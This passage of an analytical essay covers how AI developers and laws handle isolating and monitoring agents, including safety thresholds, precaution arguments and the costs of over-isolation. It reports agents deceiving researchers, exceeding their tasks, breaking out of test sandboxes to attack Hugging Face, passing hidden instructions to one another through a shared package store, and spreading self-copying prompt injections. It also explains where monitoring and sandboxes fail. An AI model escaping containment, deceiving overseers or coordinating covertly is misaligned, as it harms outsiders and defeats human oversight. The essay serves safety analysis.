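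The pause also doesn't show the effect of the rule alone, because two events prompted it. OpenAI later said the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, while it was repairing its training environment, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. Without the incident, the threshold might have led to a shorter pause or a less thorough rebuilding of the sandboxes.

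The more serious problem is that the threshold was too high to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Astra took no part in the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke containment. OpenAI had rated Sol High, so the framework did not yet require the stricter rules for its development. A model can escape from a test by defeating one weak service that its developer left connected, even if it can't defeat "many hardened real-world critical systems".

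### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and Axios reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of the company's announcements, doesn't mention one in its entries from 7 October to 9 November.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), which sets out parts of a new approach, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and says a framework to codify these practices is still in progress.

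OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It puts each model in a sandbox with limited permissions, uses a virtual machine to separate the work from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, without relying on a stop function in each researcher's program.

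OpenAI explains that models in research have not yet had all their safety training and review. Research can also involve unusually large set-ups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and training produces huge numbers of actions that no person inspects individually.

One advantage of this stage rule over the Critical threshold is that it applies to frontier models in research regardless of their hacking scores, so a test that underestimates a model doesn't leave it in a weaker sandbox. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have received the stronger isolation in July.

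When OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees use it outside the research sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Afterwards, it relies mostly on the model's training, classifiers that block dangerous actions, and monitoring of everything the model does, rather than on the sandbox.

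That order is reasonable if the behaviour tests are reliable, since a model that staff can't use for real work has little value to them. But the company gives the model its greatest exposure based partly on propensity tests, which failed to predict several of the incidents in 2026. The stage-based policy calls for permissions and classifiers at this point, but sets no minimum isolation level like the three layers it describes for research.

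Monitoring also depends on people acting quickly. OpenAI's August rule told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss an alert about a critical boundary within 30 minutes. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If that alert fell under the August rule, staff took much longer than they should have. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

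### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds than OpenAI. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold required the safeguards of the next AI Safety Level. At level 3, the highest that Anthropic put into practice under that scheme, the safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights or using the model to make weapons. They did not set a rule for isolating an agent that Anthropic's own staff were testing.

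Version 3, introduced in February 2026, relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic has to explain what its models could do, what protects against it and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A report can cover propensity and exposure as well as capability, so it is a better basis for deciding on containment than a single score. For example, Anthropic could conclude that a model needs a sealed network during hacking tests and a lighter sandbox for ordinary programming.

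The disadvantage is that Anthropic writes the argument after it has seen the results. An outsider could check whether the company had put a promised safeguard in place, but has to assess a new argument on its merits. How much Anthropic isolates an agent in internal use depends more on that argument and on the company's ordinary security decisions than on any level fixed in advance. Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing in 2026 because of a series of incidents, not because a model had crossed a threshold.

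Google DeepMind's framework keeps the if-then form, naming "critical capability levels" and setting thresholds for alerts that should go off before a model reaches them. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, an alert leads to a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. An early alert gives staff time to build a stronger sandbox. However, if the plan is written only after the alert, the rule guarantees a decision about isolation but not any particular level of isolation.

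The September 2025 version of that framework extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that can greatly speed up AI research. The reviews therefore cover more than releases, but, like OpenAI's High threshold, they leave out small tests of a dangerous model, which can also do harm. The framework also recommends security levels based on RAND's scale, which covers theft of the weights, not containment of agents.

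In 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so companies could improve considerably just by copying their rivals. The elements most often missing included a numerical limit on risk and a clear threshold for pausing development. The scores measure what companies wrote, not how well they isolate their models, and they predate the third version of Anthropic's policy.

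### Fixed steps and continuous growth

Requirements change abruptly at a threshold, while ability tends to grow more smoothly. A model just below the High threshold faces far fewer requirements than one just above it, even if nobody could tell the two apart in use. Thresholds are still practical, because a laboratory can't rebuild its sandboxes after every small improvement, and a fixed threshold is easier to check than a sliding scale. But the company has to know whether a model is above or below the threshold.

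A model can cross a capability threshold and still score below it by chance. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on some hacking task, and a model's true rate is 55%. In a test of 20 independent attempts, the model will score below 50% about a quarter of the time. If the company instead acts on any score of 35% or more, the chance of missing this model falls to about 2%. The gap between 35% and 50% is a buffer. The drawback is that a model with a true rate of only 30% would score 35% or more in about 39% of such tests, and would then get stronger isolation than the threshold requires.

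A buffer also has to allow for growth between tests and for the time it takes to build safeguards. Suppose a laboratory wants a stronger boundary in place before a model's time horizon reaches eight hours. It tests every three months and needs two months to build the boundary. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon could grow by a factor of

2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1

over those five months. The laboratory should therefore start work when it measures a horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. If it could build the boundary in two weeks, it could wait until about 4 hours 45 minutes. Preparing stronger sandboxes in advance thus lets a company set its alert closer to the real threshold.

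Companies have also spaced their tests by computing power. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least once per doubling of a model's effective training compute, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as additional hardware. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued for this spacing over the wider one Anthropic used at the time. It pointed out that models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a threefold increase might be enough to change the risk.

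OpenAI's 2025 framework ties its regular tests to deployments instead. OpenAI tests an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm during development. A laboratory worried about escapes would depend heavily on that forecast, because a model that improves unexpectedly could spend weeks in a sandbox chosen for a weaker one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with AI laws, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score on them doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, as it did in its first response to Astra. Waiting for proof would have meant more weeks of work in the weaker environment.

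### Gates based on behaviour

A company can also base a decision on how a model behaves. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but in late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the model. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

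OpenAI stopped the release of the new model because of its behaviour. A rule based only on capability could have allowed the release, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards that it considered adequate for Critical capability, and a successor at the same level might have shipped with the same protections. Behaviour also matters when a model runs on a customer's laptop, because a model that exceeds its instructions is more likely to test the limits of a sandbox.

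The result of such a gate depends on the tests the company uses. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a trap based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original hacking test and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around a reviewer that had refused one of its actions. In AISI's own simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

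Both findings may be right, because Astra could have learned to respect the restrictions in OpenAI's tests without behaving as well in other conditions. OpenAI based its trap on a past incident, and a company that trains models to avoid known failures should expect good scores on tests that resemble those failures. A gate is more convincing if it includes tests designed by outsiders that the developer has not trained against.

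A behaviour gate also cannot determine how strongly a laboratory should isolate a model's first runs, because staff need those runs to learn how the model behaves. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers, but OpenAI had already trained and run the model by then. A company needs an isolation rule before it has any results, which is a reason to prefer OpenAI's newer policy of isolating every frontier model during research.

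OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which rival developers would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would be how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a company must do to pass. Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, which is one of the main reasons Anthropic gives for not making stricter promises alone.

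### What the law requires for internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state government summaries of its assessments of these risks, by default every three months.

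Under this law, a catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's for severe harm, but a damaging escape from a test could still fall well below the law's threshold. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents that could lead to something worse, such as a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

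SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so a vague framework creates a vague legal duty. A company that promises a specific boundary takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" measures. OpenAI states that the processes in its compliance framework cover models it has released and, "in some cases", internal use that carries a risk of models circumventing oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, and it will record the conditions under which this judgement might no longer hold. The framework doesn't set an isolation level for internal use that carries this oversight risk.

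As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Faster reports could help other laboratories that use the same sandbox software, if the authorities pass on the relevant details.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code commits them to assessing the most serious risks throughout a model's life and setting risk tiers in advance, with safety margins. Its security commitments cover insider threats, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. It is less certain whether these rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

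None of the three laws sets a minimum isolation level for testing a dangerous model. One argument for leaving it out is that sandboxing technology changes quickly. Another is that a statute requiring virtual machines might encourage companies to buy them and neglect an open network connection. A law could instead require a result, such as that no single failure lets an agent under test reach outside systems, and require the developer to prove it by testing the boundary.

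Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers and others to secure the systems they control, which could include the environments where they test models. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. A reliable way to shut a model down limits how long an escape lasts but does not replace isolation, because even with OpenAI's 35-second stop, an agent would have time to send a file of stolen passwords to a stranger.

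## Precaution: the case for more isolation than measurements require

A safety margin is isolation beyond what an agent's measured capability calls for, kept because the measurement may be wrong or out of date. OpenAI's rule of isolating every frontier model during research creates such a margin for models with low hacking scores. The case for margins draws on an older debate about precaution, or what to do about a serious harm whose likelihood is unknown.

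### Margins and mistaken estimates

Suppose a laboratory's best estimate is that its model can carry out hacking tasks that take an expert two hours. To be careful, the laboratory could record two hours and choose a boundary that should hold against an eight-hour model, or it could record eight hours and choose the boundary to match. The boundary is the same either way, but the second record is wrong, and staff may not notice when a later model actually reaches eight hours. Hidden caution also accumulates, so if three teams each double the figure without telling the others, the result is eight times the original estimate.

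A laboratory that overestimates its model's capability by mistake also isolates the model more than its actual capability requires. This extra isolation isn't a safety margin, because nobody chose it or knows its size, and it will disappear when someone corrects the estimate.

Philosophers disagree about whether caution belongs in beliefs or in decisions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, some would give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety, while critics say this could distort people's beliefs over time. Stating the margin of extra isolation separately from the measurements avoids this problem.

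Some laws take this approach. The US Clean Air Act requires regulators to set air-quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety", and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites the Act as an example of precaution. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers should quantify a safety margin that accounts for any gaps in their tests of the model, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

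### The argument for a margin

The argument for extra isolation has four premises:

1. Tests understate what agents can do.
2. Agents become more capable between tests.
3. Some harms can't be undone, or fall on outsiders.
4. Extra isolation is cheap compared with those harms.
5. So people should isolate agents more than the measured capability requires.

Tests tend to understate ability, though a memorised solution can inflate a score. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five AI companies' frameworks and found that none adequately allowed for tests that miss an ability the model has (false negatives). They add that covering 99% of the routes might stop only 1% of attacks if the opponent is skilled at finding gaps. The frameworks they reviewed date from 2023 to early 2025, and some companies have improved since, as OpenAI's first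 response to Astra showed.

People can also overestimate the strength of the boundary around an agent. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have managed the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. Ptacek thinks the attack is surprising only to people who assume that OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. If he is right, OpenAI would have isolated the model too little even if it had measured the model's skill perfectly.

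The premise about harm is true of only some deployments. A developer can restore a deleted project from a backup but can't undo the theft of a customer list. The malicious package that a Claude model published during a test was online for only about an hour, as Willison notes, but other people's systems ran it in that time. Harm to outsiders also has special weight in political philosophy, where a common principle allows governments to restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Some philosophers extend this principle to severe harms of unknown probability, as long as they are scientifically plausible.

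The burden of extra isolation depends on the step. Keeping keys outside the sandbox adds little burden once it is set up, unlike using a separate machine, as in the earlier laptop example. The argument therefore supports some extra isolation, but not every increase.

### Correcting for an outdated test

As with time horizons, if capability doubles every d months, the laboratory should multiply the result of a test that is t months old by

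2^(t/d)

If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months. A model that matches the current state of the art could therefore handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as a six-month-old test result suggests.

| Age of the test | Factor if capability doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 8 months |
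|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 2.8 |

AISI's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from 8 months to 4.7, so the choice of column matters, especially for an old test.

The correction accounts for a newer model running behind a boundary chosen for an older one. A developer whose vendor keeps replacing the model needs the full correction. One who runs the same downloaded model all year needs a smaller correction, because the model itself doesn't improve, though people may give it better tools and instructions.

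The formula also gives the life of a margin. If a boundary should hold against a model m times as capable as the one tested, growth will use up the margin in

d × log₂(m)

months. With a doubling time of four months, a threefold margin lasts a little over six months. After that, the laboratory has no margin left, even if nobody has changed the sandbox.

Doubling the length of task a model can complete doesn't double the risk. Suppose that breaking a particular boundary would take a human expert 20 hours, and that a model's chance of doing it is

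1 ÷ [1 + (20/h)²]

where h is the length in hours of tasks that the model completes half the time. This curve is invented, but success rates in real tests also rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

| Task length the model manages half the time | Chance of breaking the boundary | Increase in the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles from 1 to 2 hours | From 0.25% to 1% | 4 times |
| Doubles from 20 to 40 hours | From 50% to 80% | 1.6 times |
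| Doubles from 80 to 160 hours | From 94% to 98% | 1.05 times |

The same doubling can quadruple the chance of an escape or hardly change it. It makes no difference if someone has left the network open, because the agent then has no boundary to break. The risk also depends on how often the agent tries and what it can reach. A laboratory should therefore use the factor of 2.8 to decide how skilled an attacker the boundary must withstand, but should not multiply its estimate of the risk by 2.8.

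### What the precautionary principle requires

The precautionary principle has versions of differing strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, held that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under a similar rule for agents, a laboratory couldn't justify an open network by pointing out that nobody had proved its model would misuse one. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further. It recommends taking precautions and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under that rule, a laboratory would have to show that a weaker boundary was safe before using it.

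Under maximin, a more precise rule, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely the bullet is, it seems wise to choose the second option.

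A developer who applied maximin literally to the earlier laptop example would choose no isolation, which is absurd. Every isolation level there left some chance of a $50,000 theft, so the worst case is the theft plus the cost of the isolation. That comes to $50,000 with no isolation, $50,100 with a process sandbox, $50,600 with a virtual machine and $58,000 with a separate machine.

A rival rule, minimax regret, leads to the opposite extreme. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. A developer who bought the separate machine would face a regret of at most $8,000, if no attack came. With any other level of isolation, the regret could exceed $42,000. The rule therefore favours the separate machine, even though its cost was grossly disproportionate on the earlier figures.

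Both rules fail here because they ignore how much each level of isolation reduces the probability of theft. Maximin is more sensible when an option eliminates the worst outcome. For example, if the developer moves the credentials off the laptop, an agent on that laptop can't steal them.

Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions, three of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls. The table applies them to the two running cases, with the laboratory choosing between an open and a sealed network.

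| Gardiner's condition | Coding agent on a laptop | Laboratory test with refusals reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities | Partly met, since rough estimates exist | Largely met, since the test is meant to find out what the model can do |
| The chooser cares little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum | Not met, since the developer wants the extra work | Met if a sealed network gives nearly the same information |
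| The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes | Usually not met, unless a stolen key could harm many other people | Met if an escape could seriously harm outsiders |
| The threats are realistic | Met | Met, since agents have attacked real systems during tests |

Maximin is therefore a poor guide for most developers, but a fairly good one for a laboratory deciding whether a dangerous test needs internet access. The case for maximin weakens if a sealed network would make the test useless, because the laboratory would then be giving up something it cares about.

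The condition that threats be realistic prevents people from demanding precautions against anything they can imagine. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster discusses this plausibility requirement, which another philosopher has called an "anti-paranoia requirement". It would rule out precautions against a small, old model escaping from a disconnected machine and taking over the internet. But the requirement is hard to apply when technology changes quickly. Before 2026, many people might have dismissed the idea that test agents could organise an attack through a package service.

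### Objections to maximin

Sunstein objects that maximin can be trivial, because nobody needs a principle to recommend avoiding a possible catastrophe when doing so takes little money or effort, and in most real policy disputes the precautions are expensive. But in containment, even precautions that easy are easy to miss, as with the connection left open in Irregular's tests.

He also thinks that complete uncertainty about probabilities is rare. More often, people can give a range, and sometimes the same decision is best across the whole range. Suppose a sealed network would cost a laboratory $200,000 for a test and prevent an escape that would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of that escape on an open network is between 1% and 20%, sealing the network prevents between $500,000 and $10 million of expected harm. That is more than the network costs even at the low end, so the laboratory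 doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the range started at 0.1%, the benefit could be as low as $50,000, and the laboratory would have to look harder at the evidence or at who would suffer the harm.

Collman and colleagues want AI companies to put numbers on their uncertainty, even when the numbers are guesses. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for assigning a single probability to AI doing horrific harm within 50 years. For decisions about containment, a range of probabilities is a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can criticise it, as Collman and colleagues want, and it doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

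*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. Engineers also have practices that don't require a theory of rational choice. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. A laboratory could adopt a similar goal for escapes and put two barriers around a test. If each barrier has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If the same flaw can defeat both, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

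Extra barriers also need maintenance. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding its package server after the July outage without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein's best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle, from 2003, is that it "leads in no direction at all". Regulating an activity creates risks, and so does leaving it alone, so a rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid every option, including inaction.

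Withholding agents has risks too, because an unused agent doesn't find security flaws or help with medical research. Anthropic argues that as agents take over work that once needed a person or a whole team, the benefits lost by not deploying them strongly favour adoption, provided that developers can make them safe enough. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, but withholding them does forgo real benefits. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2019) describes unlikely but enormous benefits as a mirror image of the worst case, and a rule based only on worst cases leaves them out.

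Precautions can also cause harm directly. When the researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode, Claude sometimes detected the running malware and tried to stop it. In a few runs, auto mode's classifier blocked Claude's command, so the malware kept running.

Sunstein suggests that the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. A developer may be doing this when they run an agent in a virtual machine but still install the newest packages by hand directly on their laptop.

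Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his objection assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions apply only to severe threats. They can also account for harm caused by the precautions themselves, since a precaution that raises the total risk defeats its purpose.

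This reply is weaker for the laptop, because the developer is often weighing a modest chance of theft against a modest loss of useful work, and being careful could mean reducing either one. Comparing expected losses is more helpful than appealing to precaution, unless the laptop holds a key that someone could use to harm thousands of other people.

The laboratory's risks are much less balanced, because sealing the network might only delay a test, while an escape could seriously harm outsiders. Sunstein's objection would have more force if precaution required cancelling the test, because the laboratory would then know less about a model it might later release. Isolation still lets the laboratory learn most of what it needs without putting outsiders at risk.

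### Separate sandboxes with a shared channel

Measurements can also miss what agents do together. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues that isolating agents from one another is not enough if they share a channel. In a passage Willison quotes, he points out that OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but left instructions for one another in a shared package store, which changed what the recipients did. Personal agents that different people run on different machines could pass instructions the same way through email and shared documents. A message that hijacks one agent and gets it to forward the message would then spread like a computer worm.

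Green says OpenAI's researchers have published evidence that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, but that nobody has yet seen this happen outside tests. However, agents have used public channels. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteers later found more such sites.

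The danger can grow suddenly. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the message to 20 others. If each recipient has a 4% chance of obeying and passing it on, a hijacked agent recruits 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

agents, including the first. If the chance is 6%, each agent recruits 1.2 others, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach. A test on one agent at a time would make 4% and 6% look like a small difference.

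Groups of agents may also have abilities that no member has alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that human-level general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills. This is a hypothesis, but the Hugging Face attack gives some support to the weaker claim that agents can benefit from sharing what they find.

Putting each agent in a stronger virtual machine does little about this, because the instructions arrive through a channel that the boundary allows. The extra isolation should apply to the channel. A laboratory can give each run its own copy of a service, or let agents read from a shared service but not write to it. A developer has less control over email and shared documents, but can stop an agent from sending messages without approval, so a hijacked agent can't easily pass the instructions on.

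These limits make it harder for agents to work as a team, since teammates need to communicate. A laboratory testing such a team could let the agents talk to one another while isolating them from every other run. It should then measure what the whole team can do.

### When a margin should shrink

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for giving extra weight to bad outcomes. People may not know the probabilities, or they may care more about bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence weakens only the first reason. A laboratory that learns precisely how likely an escape is can drop the isolation it added because of that uncertainty, but it may still want extra protection for outsiders.

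Each part of the margin therefore needs its own evidence.

| Reason for the margin | Evidence that would justify reducing it |
|---|---|
| The test is old | A new test of the version in use |
| The test may have missed some skills | Similar scores from outside testers who gave the model better tools and more time |
| The boundary may be weaker than its design suggests | Failed attacks on a copy of the boundary by a more capable model |
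| Other agents may influence this one | Tests of whole groups, or the removal of shared channels |
| Outsiders would suffer the harm | Proof that the agent can no longer reach their systems or data |

Time without an accident is weaker evidence than any of these. A boundary may have held only because no agent seriously tried to break it, and a record from older models is a poor guide to how the next one will behave, as AISI learned after giving agents open internet access.

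A margin can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. In a 2006 essay, Gardiner presented genetically modified crops as a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster had earlier said much the same of nuclear power. By 2024, Sunstein thought both examples looked badly out of date. He notes that further study can turn an uncertain danger into a measurable risk, though waiting for the results has its own drawbacks.

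A laboratory can isolate a new model tightly at first and write down in advance which results would let it loosen the isolation. For instance, it might start every model on a sealed network, then open a few addresses through a filter for ordinary coding tasks if a stronger model has failed to break the filter and the new model has not tried to get around it. The laboratory should set a date to review that decision, and go back to the sealed network if the model or its tools change before then.

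A developer can reduce a margin for similar reasons. For instance, after removing the keys from a laptop, they might move a hobby project from a virtual machine to a process sandbox. Putting the keys back would save little effort, so even excellent test results would be a poor reason to do it.

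## Over-containment: what too much isolation costs

Over-containment occurs when an added isolation measure costs more than the expected loss it prevents. In the laptop example with $500,000 at stake, moving from a virtual machine to a machine with no network would cost the developer another $7,400 a year and reduce the expected annual loss by only $450, for a net cost of $6,950 a year.

That calculation includes only lost work. Isolation can also frustrate people, hide an agent from a company's network security staff, and stop testers from finding out what a model can do. These effects are harder to measure, and some increase the risk that isolation is meant to reduce.

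A low test score doesn't prove that an agent is over-contained, because any safety margin looks excessive when compared with the score alone. The comparison should cover the whole plausible range of risk, including harm to outsiders. A boundary is too strict if its drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents even at the top of that range.

### Strict boundaries and badly built ones

Some problems blamed on strict isolation come from poor design. If engineers can fix a problem without weakening the protection, the boundary was badly built rather than too strict.

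Claude Cowork had a flaw of this kind, in which startup failures disabled the whole agent. Anthropic moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine to fix this, and says the change had minimal effect on security.

A second change did give up some protection. Local connectors, small programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, originally ran inside the virtual machine. Running there made them harder to audit, caused trouble when the virtual machine updated, and kept them from working with a database on the host. Anthropic moved them out and now treats them like any other software a user installs, so a malicious connector gets access that the virtual machine would have denied it.

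A poorly maintained sandbox can be as inconvenient as a strong one but protect users less. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when researchers coordinated disclosure of a flaw with the makers of a sandbox's underlying engine, a fix was typically ready the same day. But some products built on those engines were slow to adopt new versions, and one had lagged by more than 471 days. Updating that product would protect its users more than adding restrictions would.

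Finer settings can also make strict ones unnecessary. Cowork can open a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable with deletion blocked. An agent that summarises reports needs only read access, and one that edits them usually doesn't need to delete anything.

### Approval fatigue

People paid less attention to each Claude Code permission request as the number of requests grew, which is better evidence of fatigue than their 93% approval rate. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful user would approve it too, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness.

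Anthropic reports that experienced users approve an agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They watch for trouble instead of checking every step, which saves time but works only while they are watching. Anthropic also found that its own specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

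Answering requests takes paid working time even when nobody gets tired. Suppose a developer receives 50 requests a day, spends 10 seconds on each, and works 220 days a year. That comes to about 31 hours, or $1,800 at $60 an hour. The developer in the laptop example, with $50,000 at stake, expects to lose only $1,000 a year without any protection, so the requests would cost more than they saved even if they prevented every theft.

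Anthropic's process sandbox cut requests by 84%. With the same reduction, the developer would answer eight a day and spend about $290 worth of time on them in a year. The stricter boundary leads to fewer requests because the operating system enforces it, so the user has to decide only about steps that would cross it.

The remaining requests also deserve more attention. If one request in 1,000 was harmful before, and all the harmful ones involve crossing the boundary, one in 160 of those that remain is harmful. Users who find problems more often have more reason to keep reading the requests.

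Anthropic goes further with a ready-made container for Claude Code, designed to let the agent run unattended. This saves the user the most effort, but the container then has to confine the agent without anyone watching.

### Why people reject costly rules

Security researchers described the same problem long before coding agents existed. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that people often have good economic reasons to ignore security advice. The advice protects them from a small expected loss but takes a little daily effort from everyone, including the large majority whom no attacker would have harmed. He estimated that if American internet users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, the time spent would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses.

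Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies for *The Compliance Budget* (2008). They found that employees weigh the effort of following a security rule against its benefits, and that each person will put up with only limited effort on the employer's behalf. Once people reach that limit, which the paper calls their "compliance budget", they start working around the rules. A pointless restriction can therefore lead someone to ignore a useful one.

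This changes how the isolation levels compare. If a developer switches the isolation off for a share u of the time, the yearly probability of a theft is roughly

(1 − u) × p(on) + u × p(off)

In the laptop example, the probability of a theft is 2% without isolation, 0.5% with an always-on process sandbox, and 0.1% with an always-on virtual machine. If the developer bypasses the virtual machine 10% of the time, the probability rises to 0.29%. If they bypass it about 21% of the time, or one working day in five, the virtual machine offers no more protection than the sandbox. The real break-even point is probably lower, because people are most likely to bypass isolation for work that needs the network or saved credentials, which is also the riskiest work.

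There is little direct evidence on how often developers do this. In Prasakis's informal survey, most coding-agent users had no sandbox, but that doesn't show whether they had tried one and given up. The rise in automatic approvals among experienced Claude Code users is consistent with people dropping precautions that slow them down.

Someone who favours precaution can reply that an attacker can exploit a missing safeguard however inconvenient it would have been. Herley's argument also works best when the person who takes the precaution would bear the loss. If a stolen key lets a thief poison software that thousands of people install, a developer can rationally reject a precaution that those people would gladly have paid for, so an employer could be right to enforce it.

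Even so, the employer should prefer precautions that take no daily effort. Moving a publishing key off the laptop inconveniences the developer once, while a rule against connecting to the internet gets in the way whenever the agent needs a library. If outsiders face a serious risk and the work needs a strict boundary, the employer should also make that boundary hard to switch off and provide a quick way to request exceptions.

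### Agents that monitoring software can't see

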